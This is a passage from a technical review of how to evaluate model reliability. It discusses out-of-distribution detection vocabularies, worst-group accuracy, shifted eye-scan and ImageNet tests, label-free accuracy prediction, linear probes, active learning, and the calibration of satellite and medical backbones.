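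The method needs the right negative labels to work well. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several vocabularies on their 655 pictures with eight vision-language models. The table gives the average false positive rates.

| Negative labels | Average FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| None, best of seven scores | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from the WordNet dictionary | 74.6% |
| About 20 similar classes for each known class, generated by GPT-5.4 | 58.6% |
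| WordNet and generated labels together | 58.8% |
| The true names of the unknown classes | 13.8% |

The WordNet method is designed to keep words that are far from every known class, so it misses unknown classes that are similar to known ones. The order reverses on a set of plant pictures unrelated to ImageNet, where the WordNet labels miss 1.2% of the unknown pictures and the generated labels miss 40.4%. The choice of vocabulary largely determines which unknown classes the system detects.

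Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from the last row that the models' features are good enough and that the vocabulary is what limits detection. The evidence supports this for images whose class someone can name in advance, but a user who could list the unknown classes could add them to the classifier. Adding more guessed labels is not a complete solution either, because the false positive rate rose to 60.9% when the team merged ten rounds of generated labels, an average of about 74 per known class.

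Other recent comparisons have not found a clear winner either. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* reports that no CLIP-based detector consistently beat the others across its three benchmarks. In zero-shot tests on ImageNet, Gabetni and colleagues report that their pruned ensemble beat ViLU, a method that trains an extra network to predict errors, by 1.3 points of AUROC. That gain is useful for a method that needs no training, but much smaller than the 5.2 points Plex's baseline gained on ImageNet by using a different detection score. Anyone testing a new extension for detection should therefore first test the unextended model with several scores and, for vision-language models, several vocabularies.

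## Measuring accuracy under changed inputs and on rare groups

A drawing of a dog or a photograph of a rare terrier has a correct label, unlike an input from an unknown class. To test a model on such inputs, evaluators fine-tune it on one source, choose its settings with held-out data from that source, and run it unchanged on the ordinary test set and each shifted one. They report accuracy and log loss on every test set. Log loss can expose problems that don't show up in accuracy, because a model may make only a few more mistakes on shifted data but be far more confident in those mistakes.

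Researchers must choose the settings without using the shifted data. On RETINA's eye scans, for example, Tran and colleagues chose among fine-tuned models by how well each model deferred on unshifted scans.

### An average that hides a failing group

Suppose a test set has ten groups of pictures of equal size. Model A is right on 90% of the pictures in every group. Model B is right on 95% in nine groups and on 45% in the tenth.

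| | Mean accuracy | 25th percentile over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 95% | 45% |

The two models have the same mean accuracy, and the one that fails a whole group has the higher 25th percentile. A suite therefore also needs to report a lower percentile or the accuracy on the worst group. Failures on rare groups are even easier to miss. If a group makes up 1% of the test set, its accuracy can fall from 95% to 45% while overall accuracy drops by only half a percentage point.

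Such failures often come from a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the label in most of the training data but does not determine it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists textures, backgrounds, rare words, clinical rules of thumb, race and gender among the shortcuts from earlier studies. Waterbirds, a common test, places land birds and water birds on backgrounds of land or water. Most training pictures match the bird to its usual background, so a model can do well on average by using the background. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports only 57.3% accuracy on the worst group after ordinary training.

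### A reversal on eye scans

RETINA's country split trains models on American scans and tests them on Indian ones. The table compares the large Plex models and their baselines, which lack the Plex extensions, with the best earlier models, which Band and colleagues trained from scratch using an older architecture, ResNet-50.

| Model | Pretraining | Accuracy, American | Accuracy, Indian | Log loss, American | Log loss, Indian |
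|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ensemble | None | 91.6% | 87.6% | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, single | None | 90.9% | 86.8% | 0.29 | 1.07 |
| Unextended baseline | ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 87.2% | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Plex | ImageNet-21K | 89.8% | 88.4% | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Unextended baseline | JFT | 88.7% | 85.5% | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Plex | JFT | 90.0% | 88.8% | 0.28 | 0.45 |

Someone using a suite with only the American test would have chosen the ResNet-50 ensemble and concluded that pretraining on web pictures doesn't help with eye scans. Tran and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for that result, which is that the scans look too different from the pretraining pictures. If the suite had included only the Indian test, its user would have recommended Plex everywhere, and an American clinic using Plex would have got about 680 more wrong answers on the 42,670 test scans.

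The reversal in accuracy is small. Plex's lead of 1.2 points on the Indian scans amounts to 35 of 2,929 scans, and if the two models' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points. The difference in log loss is much larger. A model that gave both answers a probability of 50% on every scan would have a log loss of 0.69. The ensemble's log loss on the Indian scans is worse than that, although 87.6% of its answers are right.

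Plex's probabilities are also poor on the Indian scans. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its accuracy on those scans would have a log loss of 0.37 at the ensemble's accuracy and 0.35 at Plex's. Both models have a higher log loss than this, whereas on the American scans both have a lower log loss than the equivalent figures (0.29 and 0.33). Plex is less overconfident than the ensemble, but a clinic in India would still need to correct Plex's probabilities.

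The ensemble can still tell diseased eyes from healthy ones, with an AUROC of 94.1% on the Indian scans and 92.5% on the American ones, though these figures aren't strictly comparable because the mix of patients differs. The main fault is therefore in the size of the probabilities, not their order, and recalibrating on a modest number of labelled Indian scans might fix much of it.

Pretraining and the Plex extensions seem to have different effects. On Indian scans, the pretrained models without the extensions have a much lower log loss than the ResNet-50 ensemble but are less accurate. The extensions add 1.2 points of accuracy to the model pretrained on ImageNet-21K and 3.3 points to the one pretrained on JFT. However, Plex is a transformer and ResNet-50 is a convolutional network. The comparison includes no transformer trained from scratch, so it can't separate the effect of pretraining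 from that of architecture.

### Changed versions of ImageNet

Tran and colleagues plotted accuracy, log loss and the Brier score on the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C, the hard photographs of ImageNet-A, the re-collected photographs of ImageNetV2, and the art, cartoons and toys of ImageNet-R. Larger models did better on all four, and pretraining on JFT beat pretraining on ImageNet-21K. Models with BatchEnsemble also outperformed those without it.

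ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Choosing among fewer or different classes can change accuracy by itself, so to measure the drop caused by the shift, evaluators should compare accuracy on each set with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same 200 classes.

The scores from 2022 are out of date, but the problem they measured remains. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) examined methods that help CLIP classify unfamiliar images. These methods make 64 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image, keep those on which CLIP is most confident, and average the predictions. Some also take a training step on each image. On ImageNet-A, choosing which copies to keep accounted for 18.9 percentage points of accuracy and the averaging method for 2.1, while the training step made no measurable difference.

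Readers can learn little from a score on ImageNet-A unless the evaluator states how the model processed each picture. A suite should process pictures the same way for every model.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam also found that for 49 to 73% of the remaining errors, at least one copy of the picture had led to the right answer. Choosing copies perfectly would have added 12 to 27 points. Confidence was not a reliable way to choose, because on these pictures it ranked right copies above wrong ones only about half the time (an AUROC of 0.50), compared with an AUROC of 0.79 over all pictures for the same encoder. Accounting for how much of the picture each crop contains improved accuracy on 14 of 15 datasets. These tests used CLIP ViT-B/16, an old backbone that is still common in research.

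Newer backbones also depend on familiar surroundings. *Stranger Things* (2026) tested three generations of the DINO vision models by training a linear head on frozen features. The accuracy gap between objects in typical and atypical settings was 19.3 points for DINOv1, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. *Stranger Things* notes that the gap grew with the amount of pretraining data, but the three versions also differ in other aspects of their training. DINOv3 may still be more accurate than the other two in both settings, despite its wider gap.

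Much of that gap came from the head. Training DINOv3's head on pictures with objects pasted into other scenes shrank the gap to between 6.0 and 9.2 points, depending on the method, with no change to the backbone. The features must therefore have contained enough information to recognize many of the displaced objects. A suite that tests frozen backbones could report this gap for both an ordinary head and one trained on varied backgrounds, to show how much of the problem a user can fix by retraining only the head.

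### Neighbouring video frames

A model may recognize a dog in one frame of a video but not in the next, although a person would hardly notice the change. ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust test for this with sets of similar frames that people have checked. Anchor accuracy is the share of sets in which the model is right on one chosen frame, the anchor. Pm-k accuracy is stricter and counts a set as correct only if the model is right on the anchor and on every similar frame up to k steps before or after it. If a model is right on 85 of 100 anchors but fails on a nearby frame in 15 of those 85 sets, its anchor accuracy is 85% and its pm-k accuracy is 70%.

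The extensions barely improved pm-k accuracy. In Tran and colleagues' results, the large baseline, the large Plex model and the large BatchEnsemble scored similarly, with BatchEnsemble slightly ahead. Pretraining data mattered more. A base-sized BatchEnsemble pretrained on JFT beat both the large baseline and the large BatchEnsemble pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which have almost four times as many weights. Ensemble members that share most of their weights apparently tend to fail on the same frame, so averaging them helps little.

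### Groups of similar pictures

To test subpopulation shift in images, Tran and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into groups of similar pictures and measured accuracy on groups absent from training. They plot the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of accuracy across the groups, but their main comparison uses the 25th, which can miss a failing group, as in the example above.

Plex did better than the baseline on both typical and weak groups. Removing the heteroscedastic head lowered accuracy slightly, particularly on CIFAR-100, and BatchEnsemble contributed more than the head did. But the largest difference was between all these models and an earlier one without large-scale pretraining, so the extensions account for only part of the improvement on unseen groups.

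These groups are probably too easy for current backbones. According to *DINOv3* (2025), a linear head on the largest model's frozen features reaches 99.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 96.0% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, that leaves about 40 errors in 10,000 test images, or an average of about 1.3 per group if there are 30 equal groups.

Groups with few test pictures can also score low by chance. If a model has a true accuracy of 95% on each of 100 groups, and each group has 100 test pictures, the measured 5th percentile of group accuracy will be about 91% and the worst group will typically score about 89%. Evaluators should calculate how low scores could fall by chance before they call a group weak, and then confirm the result on new pictures from that group.

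The problem is worse when engineers use very small groups to choose a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting shortcuts and selected models by their average accuracy across groups in the validation data. These validation scores were well above the final test scores. In one experiment on photographs of faces, relying on them also led to applying the correction in the wrong place in the network. With only two validation examples from a minority group, a long search over settings will eventually find a model that classifies both correctly by luck.

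Many datasets have no group labels. Kumar proposes finding the affected training examples after ordinary training by having the model classify each example twice, with and without a fixed disturbance, and flagging those whose predicted label changes. Kumar's explanation is that the model relies on a shared shortcut for typical examples but fits the exceptions one by one, so a small change is more likely to alter its predictions on the exceptions. Giving the flagged examples more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known. This is a single author's result on a dataset with one strong shortcut, but the test takes little compute, and a suite builder could use it to suggest groups for people to inspect.

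### Word overlap and mentions of identity

HANS tests whether a language model assumes that one sentence follows from another because they share words. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" contain the same words, but neither follows from the other. A model that learned this shortcut from MNLI will get such pairs wrong. CivilCommentsIdentity tests for a similar shortcut in toxicity detection, where a model may treat the mention of a religion or sexual orientation as a sign of abuse.

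Tran and colleagues give each T5 model a "generalization" score from 0 to 1, but do not name the metric in their tables. The table below shows these scores for three groups of difficult or rare inputs.

| Test set | Method | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Unextended baseline | 0.648 | 0.749 | 0.817 |
| HANS | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.619 | 0.739 | 0.807 |
| HANS | Plex | 0.590 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
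| CivilCommentsIdentity | Unextended baseline | 0.795 | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| CivilCommentsIdentity | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.806 | 0.814 | 0.822 |
| CivilCommentsIdentity | Plex | 0.786 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| NaLUE-tail | Unextended baseline | 0.878 | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| NaLUE-tail | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.854 | 0.858 | 0.830 |
| NaLUE-tail | Plex | 0.851 | 0.873 | 0.871 |

Larger models do much better on HANS, where the baseline gains 0.169 from small to large and Plex gains 0.213. They do only slightly better on comments that mention identities. On the rare chatbot intents of NaLUE-tail, the baseline gets worse as it gets larger, and the small baseline has the best score of all nine models.

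On HANS, the baseline leads among small and large models, and Plex leads among base-sized ones. Tran and colleagues write that Plex is the most competitive of the three for moderate and large models on these groups, but their table contradicts this for large models on HANS and for both sizes on identity mentions. They also write that BatchEnsemble, deep ensembles and Gaussian-process heads significantly improve every aspect of performance on the two sets. But on identity mentions, all of these methods scored below the base-sized baseline, and only Monte Carlo dropout scored above it.

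Ordinary test data would not have revealed most of this. The three large models score between 0.963 and 0.965 on MNLI, so they look equally good and nearly perfect. MNLI-mismatched, which uses different genres, adds almost nothing, because the base-sized baseline scores 0.937 there and 0.938 on the original genres. Changing from Wikipedia discussions to comments on news sites has a larger effect, lowering the same baseline's toxicity-detection score from 0.888 to 0.820.

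It is unclear why size helps with one shortcut and not the other. Earlier work that Tran and colleagues cite suggests that large pretrained models can overcome a shortcut if the training data include a few counterexamples. MNLI may have enough pairs with overlapping words and a negative answer, while WikipediaTalk may have too few harmless comments that mention identities. Counting such examples in both training sets would be a simple first check.

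A single score for all identities can hide poor performance on one of them, just as overall accuracy can. A model might wrongly flag 2% of harmless comments that mention one religion and 12% of those that mention another. The false-alarm rate for each identity at the threshold in use matters more to a moderator than the pooled score.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

All these tests need labelled examples of the shifted data, which a hospital or website usually lacks when its data first change. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether evaluators can predict accuracy from unlabelled data instead, and compares ten algorithms for doing this on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models.

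One of the simplest algorithms, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled validation data to choose a confidence threshold so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of the validation examples and 90% of its predictions have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If only 75% of its predictions on new data exceed 0.7, ATC predicts an accuracy of 75%. Another algorithm, Agreement, bases its estimate on how often different models give the same answer.

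Yu and colleagues scored each algorithm with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the algorithm ranks the models in their true order of accuracy, about 0 if its ranking is unrelated to that order, and −1 if its ranking is the exact reverse. They called an algorithm effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Shifted dataset | ATC | Agreement | Effective algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
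| CIFAR-10-C, corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-C, most severe corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R, renditions | 0.74 | 0.93 | 4 |
| ImageNet-A, misclassified photographs | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| ImageNet-Vid, video frames | −0.10 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Camelyon17, tissue from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | 1 |
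| CelebA, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert, ill white women | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The results only partly support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that current algorithms work on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts. More algorithms were effective on ImageNetV2, a natural shift, than on the artificially corrupted ImageNet-C, and nine worked on NICO++, a set of photographs with different backgrounds. ATC was effective on 19 of the 29 datasets and Agreement on 20, but neither was effective on any of the three rare groups, where a warning would be most useful.

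Confident mistakes explain part of this failure. In CelebA, most blond people in the training pictures are women, so models often label blond men "not blond" with high confidence, and ATC counts these wrong predictions as probably correct. When Yu and colleagues grouped another dataset by category, without a strong shortcut, average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. The shortcut therefore seems to cause the failure, since small or unusual groups alone are not enough to cause it.

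Another algorithm, which compares the mix of labels a model predicts with the mix in the validation data, had a correlation of −0.92 on CelebA and −0.96 on Waterbirds. Each of these test groups contains only one class, so a model that correctly labels every blond man "blond" departs as far as possible from the validation mix, and the algorithm ranks it near the bottom. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm's design assumes the mix of labels changes little, and included it to show where it fails.

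Even a perfect rank correlation doesn't show that a model is good enough to use. An algorithm that predicts accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for three models has a rank correlation of 1 if their true accuracies are 60%, 50% and 40%. Such predictions can help evaluators choose among models or decide which new data to label first, but evaluators need labels from the new source to decide whether to use a model. With 400 random labeled examples, they can estimate an accuracy near 90% to within about three percentage points. Only about four of those examples would come from a group that makes up 1% of the data, so evaluators have to sample rare groups separately.

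## Testing frozen features and learning from few labels

A suite can test a pretrained backbone without changing its weights. The usual method is to train a linear probe, a single-layer head, on the frozen features. Probes take little compute, and many people use satellite and medical models this way, sometimes because the developers release only the features.

### Fitting a linear probe

The procedure has four steps:

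1. Draw a fixed number of labelled pictures from each class. Plex uses 1, 5, 10 or 25.
2. Run each picture through the backbone once and store its features h(x).
3. Fit a logistic regression to the stored features.
4. Run the test pictures through the same backbone and head, and measure accuracy, log loss and calibration.

Logistic regression gives each class k a weight vector w_k and an offset b_k, and applies the softmax to the scores w_k · h(x) + b_k. Training minimizes log loss on the labelled pictures, usually with a penalty on large weights.

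Other few-shot studies often use linear regression, but Tran and colleagues preferred logistic regression because it produces probabilities, which they needed to measure uncertainty. Linear regression might score a picture 1.2 for dog, −0.3 for cat and 0.1 for fox. Accuracy is still easy to measure by taking the highest score as the answer, but these scores can't be probabilities, so log loss and calibration have no clear meaning.

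Giving every backbone the same head isolates the features, but comparing calibration also requires a comparable penalty on large weights. With one image per ImageNet class, the probe has 1,000 training examples and about a million weights, so it can usually classify every training example correctly. Without a penalty, training would then keep enlarging the weights, because larger weights raise the confidence of answers that are already correct. Doubling all the weights and offsets has the same effect on the probabilities as a temperature of 0.5. The strength of the penalty therefore largely sets the probe's confidence, and two teams using different penalties could get similar accuracy but very different calibration from the same backbone. The same penalty also restricts the probe more when a backbone's feature values are small. A suite should rescale the features and choose the penalty by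 one rule for every backbone.

### Few-shot results in Plex

Tran and colleagues fitted probes on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the seven small image sets. The choice of pretrained model changed average accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and BatchEnsemble was among the best. Larger backbones did better.

More surprisingly, models pretrained on ImageNet-21K beat those pretrained on the much larger JFT on every few-shot measure except calibration. After fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, the JFT models did better. Tran and colleagues suggest that ImageNet-21K is closer to the nine datasets on average, and that this matters less once a model has enough labels. ImageNet's classes are all in ImageNet-21K, so a probe on ImageNet only has to recover distinctions that the backbone has already learned from labelled pictures.

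More pretraining data did help within JFT. With 10 examples per ImageNet class, a model pretrained on 300 million JFT images stopped improving at 73.0% accuracy, while one pretrained on 4 billion images reached 74.6%.

A probe's accuracy can understate what a user could get from the same labels, since full training did better on ImageNet with five or more examples per class. The probe did better with one example per class, probably because full training overfit. The team compared the two methods only on ImageNet.

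Few-shot calibration hardly differed between methods, model sizes or pretraining sets. Tran and colleagues call the problem unsolved, and important because a few-shot model makes more mistakes and depends heavily on which examples it was given. All the probes were logistic regressions, which may partly explain the similar results. Detection of unknown classes did vary, with BatchEnsemble noticeably better on the two dataset pairs tested and ImageNet-21K pretraining again better than JFT.

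### Choosing which pictures to label

In few-shot learning, someone draws the labelled examples at random. In active learning, the model's own uncertainty decides which pictures people label next. Plex uses margin sampling, which picks the pictures with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities. Suppose a model has three unlabelled pictures to choose from:

| Picture | Dog | Cat | Fox | Margin |
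|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

Margin sampling sends picture A to the raters first because the model gives "dog" and "cat" nearly equal probabilities. Selecting by lowest confidence or highest entropy would send picture B first.

In each round, people label a batch of pictures, and engineers fine-tune the model on all the labels collected so far. The model then scores the remaining pictures again. Tran and colleagues started with an average of two labels per class, added half a label per class in each round and stopped at 20 per class. They compared margin sampling with random choice. For Plex pretrained on JFT, the last column shows how many fewer labels margin sampling needed to match the best accuracy from random choice.

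| Dataset | Labels at the start | Maximum labels | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 200 | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 2,000 | 31.6% |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 20,000 | 35.9% |
| Places365 | 730 | 7,300 | 10.3% |

On CIFAR-10, margin sampling needed 125 labels to match random selection's best accuracy, assuming random selection needed all 200. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, margin sampling saved about 20% of the labels.

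Margin sampling saved no labels without pretraining. The untrained model began at about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and needed roughly 200 labels, almost the whole budget, to reach 30%. A pretrained model went from 50% to 60% with about ten labels. When a model misclassifies most images, its margins are probably a poor guide to which labels it needs, so the method works only once the features are good.

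These savings are calculated as if every label cost the same. Pictures with small margins may also be ambiguous to people, so they may take longer to label or need several raters. The loop fine-tunes the backbone in every round, so it does not test frozen features.

### Sixteen backbones on satellite images

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a large test of calibration with frozen backbones. None of the 152 papers on satellite-image models that they audited reported a calibration metric. They compared eight backbones pretrained on satellite or aerial images, seven pretrained on ordinary photographs, and a baseline with untrained random features. They trained a logistic-regression probe on each one's features for four classification datasets with 10 to 45 classes. They chose the regularization penalty for accuracy, not calibration.

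On clean test images, the two pretrained groups performed nearly the same. The satellite group had an average accuracy of 84.7% and an ECE of 3.4%, and the photograph group had 83.9% and 3.8%. The random baseline had an accuracy of only 73.9%, but its ECE of 3.9% was too close to theirs to distinguish trained features from untrained ones on clean images.

The team then added three kinds of artificial damage to the test images, at five levels of severity, and left the probes unchanged. The table gives the average ECE.

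| Damage | Pretraining images | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | Satellite | 12% | 29% | 40% | 49% | 56% |
| Cloud and shadow | Photographs | 9% | 17% | 24% | 32% | 39% |
| Sensor noise | Satellite | 29% | 59% | 69% | 73% | 74% |
| Sensor noise | Photographs | 14% | 28% | 43% | 55% | 55% |
| Motion blur | Satellite | 5% | 8% | 17% | 26% | 33% |
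| Motion blur | Photographs | 4% | 5% | 7% | 14% | 19% |

The satellite group has the larger error in all 15 cells, and almost every model was overconfident. But the cells share backbones and datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 15 independent confirmations. The groups also overlap. Under level 3 cloud, the satellite backbone Panopticon had an ECE of 23%, lower than five of the seven photograph backbones.

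The most severe levels matter less in practice because the models are too inaccurate to be useful at those levels. Average accuracy over all 16 backbones fell to 15% under level 5 cloud, which covers the whole image, and to 8% under level 5 noise. The milder levels are closer to what a user might accept. At these levels, the gap between the groups is small for cloud and blur but already 15 points for sensor noise.

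Some datasets include image bands outside the visible range, and the team used whichever bands gave each backbone the best accuracy. This choice does not explain the gap, because on the two datasets where every backbone received the same ordinary colour images, ECE under level 3 cloud was still 44% for the satellite group and 25% for the photograph group.

The pattern also appeared on five datasets where the model labels every pixel. From clean images to level 5 blur, ECE grew by an average factor of 4.75 for satellite backbones and 3.47 for the other backbones. For noise, the factors were 8.30 and 7.34.

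### Rankings under damage and with fewer labels

To test whether clean results identify the best backbone for damaged images, Lehmann and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Between clean images and level 3 cloud, about 83 of the 120 pairs of backbones kept their order on accuracy (τ = 0.39). On ECE, about 64 pairs did (τ = 0.07), when chance would give 60. Each value is imprecise with only 16 backbones, but the correlations fell with severity for all three kinds of damage. The ECE rankings at levels 3 and 5 of cloud agreed much better with each other (τ = 0.72), so some backbones are better calibrated than others under cloud, but ECE on clean images does not predict which ones.

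Reducing the number of training labels had a similar effect. The team refitted the probes on between 1% and 75% of the training data, using five random draws for each amount. The 1% samples contained about 3 to 12 images per class, depending on the dataset. Between the rankings at 1% and 75%, τ was 0.75 for accuracy but only 0.28 for ECE. Someone with few labels can therefore use an accuracy ranking from a larger study with some confidence, but should measure calibration again.

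### Attempts to repair the probe

Lehmann and colleagues fitted a temperature on 400 clean images for each dataset. Under level 3 cloud, this raised the satellite group's ECE from 40.0% to 40.3% and the photograph group's from 24.1% to 25.1%. This agrees with earlier findings that a temperature fitted on ordinary data may not help under shift.

Ensembles of five probes gave mixed results. Under level 5 cloud, the ensemble lowered ECE by 18 points for one satellite backbone, OLMo-Base, but raised it by almost 3 for another, Prithvi. A logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a single best solution, so five fully fitted copies would be identical. To make the members differ, the team used random starting points and a different optimizer from the ordinary probe's. This makes the cause of the ECE changes hard to identify. A single probe trained with the ensemble's optimizer would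 show how much came from averaging.

A Gaussian-process head roughly halved ECE on images with severe cloud, with similar accuracy, but tripled ECE on clean images, from 3.6% to 10.8%. This could happen if the head just lowers confidence on every image. The head was also hard to fit and gave stable results only after the team switched to a simpler version and tuned it further.

Deferring the least confident 10% of images did not solve the problem either. It stopped improving accuracy as damage increased, because many of the errors were made with high confidence. On chest X-rays, *SpatialUQ* (Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) found that low confidence identified a probe's worst predictions with an AUROC of 0.095 for CLIP and 0.206 for BiomedCLIP, far below chance. However, the task allows 14 findings per scan, so a low top probability may indicate a healthy patient.

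### Possible causes of the satellite gap

Lehmann and colleagues suspect that satellite pretraining makes features too rigid. They compared each backbone's features for clean and damaged versions of the same images with a measure called centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X holds the features of one clean image, and the same row of Y holds those of its damaged copy. In both matrices, each feature's average has been subtracted. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if damage does not change how the images are arranged relative to one another.

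The average was about 0.82 for satellite backbones and 0.61 for the others. If the features barely move, the probe receives almost the same input as before and its confidence stays about the same, even when the damage has removed the information needed for the right answer. In the satellite group, 14% of predictions were wrong with confidence above 0.9 and a larger-than-median change in features, compared with 6% in the photograph group.

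The evidence is only correlational. Backbones with more rigid features tended to lose more calibration under all 15 kinds and levels of damage, but the median correlation was a modest 0.39, and only six of the 15 correlations were statistically significant. Panopticon is an exception, with rigid features (a CKA of 0.79) but the lowest rate of these confident errors (3%). The team suggests that Panopticon's pretraining on many types of sensor may explain this, but did not test it.

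The team leaves other explanations for the gap open. Developers who pretrain on photographs often blur the pictures and change their colours, while those who use satellite images mostly crop, flip or mask them, so the photograph backbones may have been trained on similar damage. The groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Removing cloudy images from satellite pretraining sets is unlikely to be the cause, since the gap also appears with noise and blur. To isolate the cause, researchers would need backbones that differ only in pretraining data.

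### Medical backbones

Huang and Razavian (2026), in *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about specialized pretraining. They fitted linear probes on nine datasets, three each of eye photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They tested five backbones on each dataset: two specialized for that type of image, the broader biomedical model BioMedCLIP, and two general models, DINOv2 and one trained to classify ImageNet-21K images. They put the total at seven backbones in the text, but their results include nine.

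A specialist had the lowest ECE on seven of the nine datasets, and BioMedCLIP had the lowest on the other two. But the results for one set of eye photographs show why ECE is a poor basis for this conclusion. Half of the set's 336 training photographs are normal, and the rest are split equally among glaucoma, cataract and other retinal disease. The last row shows what a model would score if it gave every photograph these class frequencies as its predicted probabilities, assuming that the test set has the same mix.

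| Backbone | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound-MAE (eye specialist) | 4.4% | 0.67 | 1.26 |
| ImageNet-21K | 7.5% | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| BioMedCLIP | 8.4% | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| RETFound-DINOv2 (eye specialist) | 8.6% | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| DINOv2 | 15.4% | 0.58 | 1.09 |
| Class frequencies only | 0% | 0.67 | 1.24 |

The backbone with the best ECE had the worst Brier score and log loss, and its probabilities were about as useful as the class frequencies. The same thing happened on IDRiD, a set of eye photographs with five grades of diabetic retinopathy. RETFound-MAE again had the lowest ECE, but its Brier score of 0.73 and log loss of 1.43 were almost the same as the 0.74 and 1.44 that always predicting the class frequencies would give.

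Log loss gives better support for the study's conclusion, since a specialist was best, or tied for best, on eight of the nine datasets. But specialization alone wasn't enough. MRM, a chest X-ray specialist, had a higher log loss than DINOv2 on two of the three X-ray sets. Huang and Razavian attribute the specialists' advantage to high-quality specialized data combined with self-supervised training, which needs no labels.

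They also conclude that supervised pretraining worsens calibration, because the ImageNet-21K model had the highest ECE on seven datasets. But that model was the only backbone in the study pretrained to predict class labels, so its pretraining data could equally be the cause.

Temperature scaling reduced the differences between backbones but did not remove them. On CRC100K, a set of colorectal tissue slides, it lowered the ImageNet-21K model's ECE from 19.9% to 8.2%, still well above the 2.7% of CTransPath, a model specialized for tissue images. Label smoothing, which trains the probe to give a little probability to every wrong class, often worsened calibration for good backbones. It raised CTransPath's ECE on the same slides from 3.0% to 12.9%, probably by making an already well-calibrated model underconfident.

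Some of the temperature-scaled results look wrong. For DINOv2 on the eye dataset APTOS2019, log loss rose from 0.73 to 1.31 and AUROC fell from 90.4% to 60.1%. Temperature scaling only divides all the logits by one fitted number, which should not do this, so the probe had probably changed too. The tissue results are safer for judging recalibration because their accuracy stayed nearly the same.

### Prediction sets

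Huang and Razavian also used conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes instead of one answer. The user chooses an acceptable miss rate α, and the set then contains the true class with a probability of at least 1 − α. The method needs no further training:

1. For each labelled calibration image, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class.
2. Sort these n scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
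3. For a new image, include every class for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, each set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. Probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 give a set of two classes, while 0.92, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01 give a set of one.

The guarantee holds on average over all images, so the sets may miss a rare disease at a rate above α. It also requires calibration and test images to come from the same source, so it can fail on a new hospital's scans.

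In the study, the prediction sets contained the true class at least as often as guaranteed for every backbone, so set size is the more useful comparison. UNI, a model for tissue images, and Rad-DINO, a model for X-rays, gave much smaller sets than the other backbones, while the models for eye images gave only slightly smaller ones. Set size was more closely related to accuracy than to calibration.

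Recalibration did not make the prediction sets smaller. With two classes it cannot, because temperature scaling keeps all the scores in the same order, so the threshold moves with them and every set stays the same. With more classes the sets can change, but better ECE does not guarantee that they will shrink. A suite that reports prediction sets should therefore give their average size and coverage for each class, on ordinary and shifted data.

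Huang and Razavian tested only ordinary data, so their results don't contradict the satellite study, where the gap between the groups appeared only on damaged images. It is unknown whether specialist medical models stay better calibrated on scans from other equipment.

### From frozen features to a fine-tuned model

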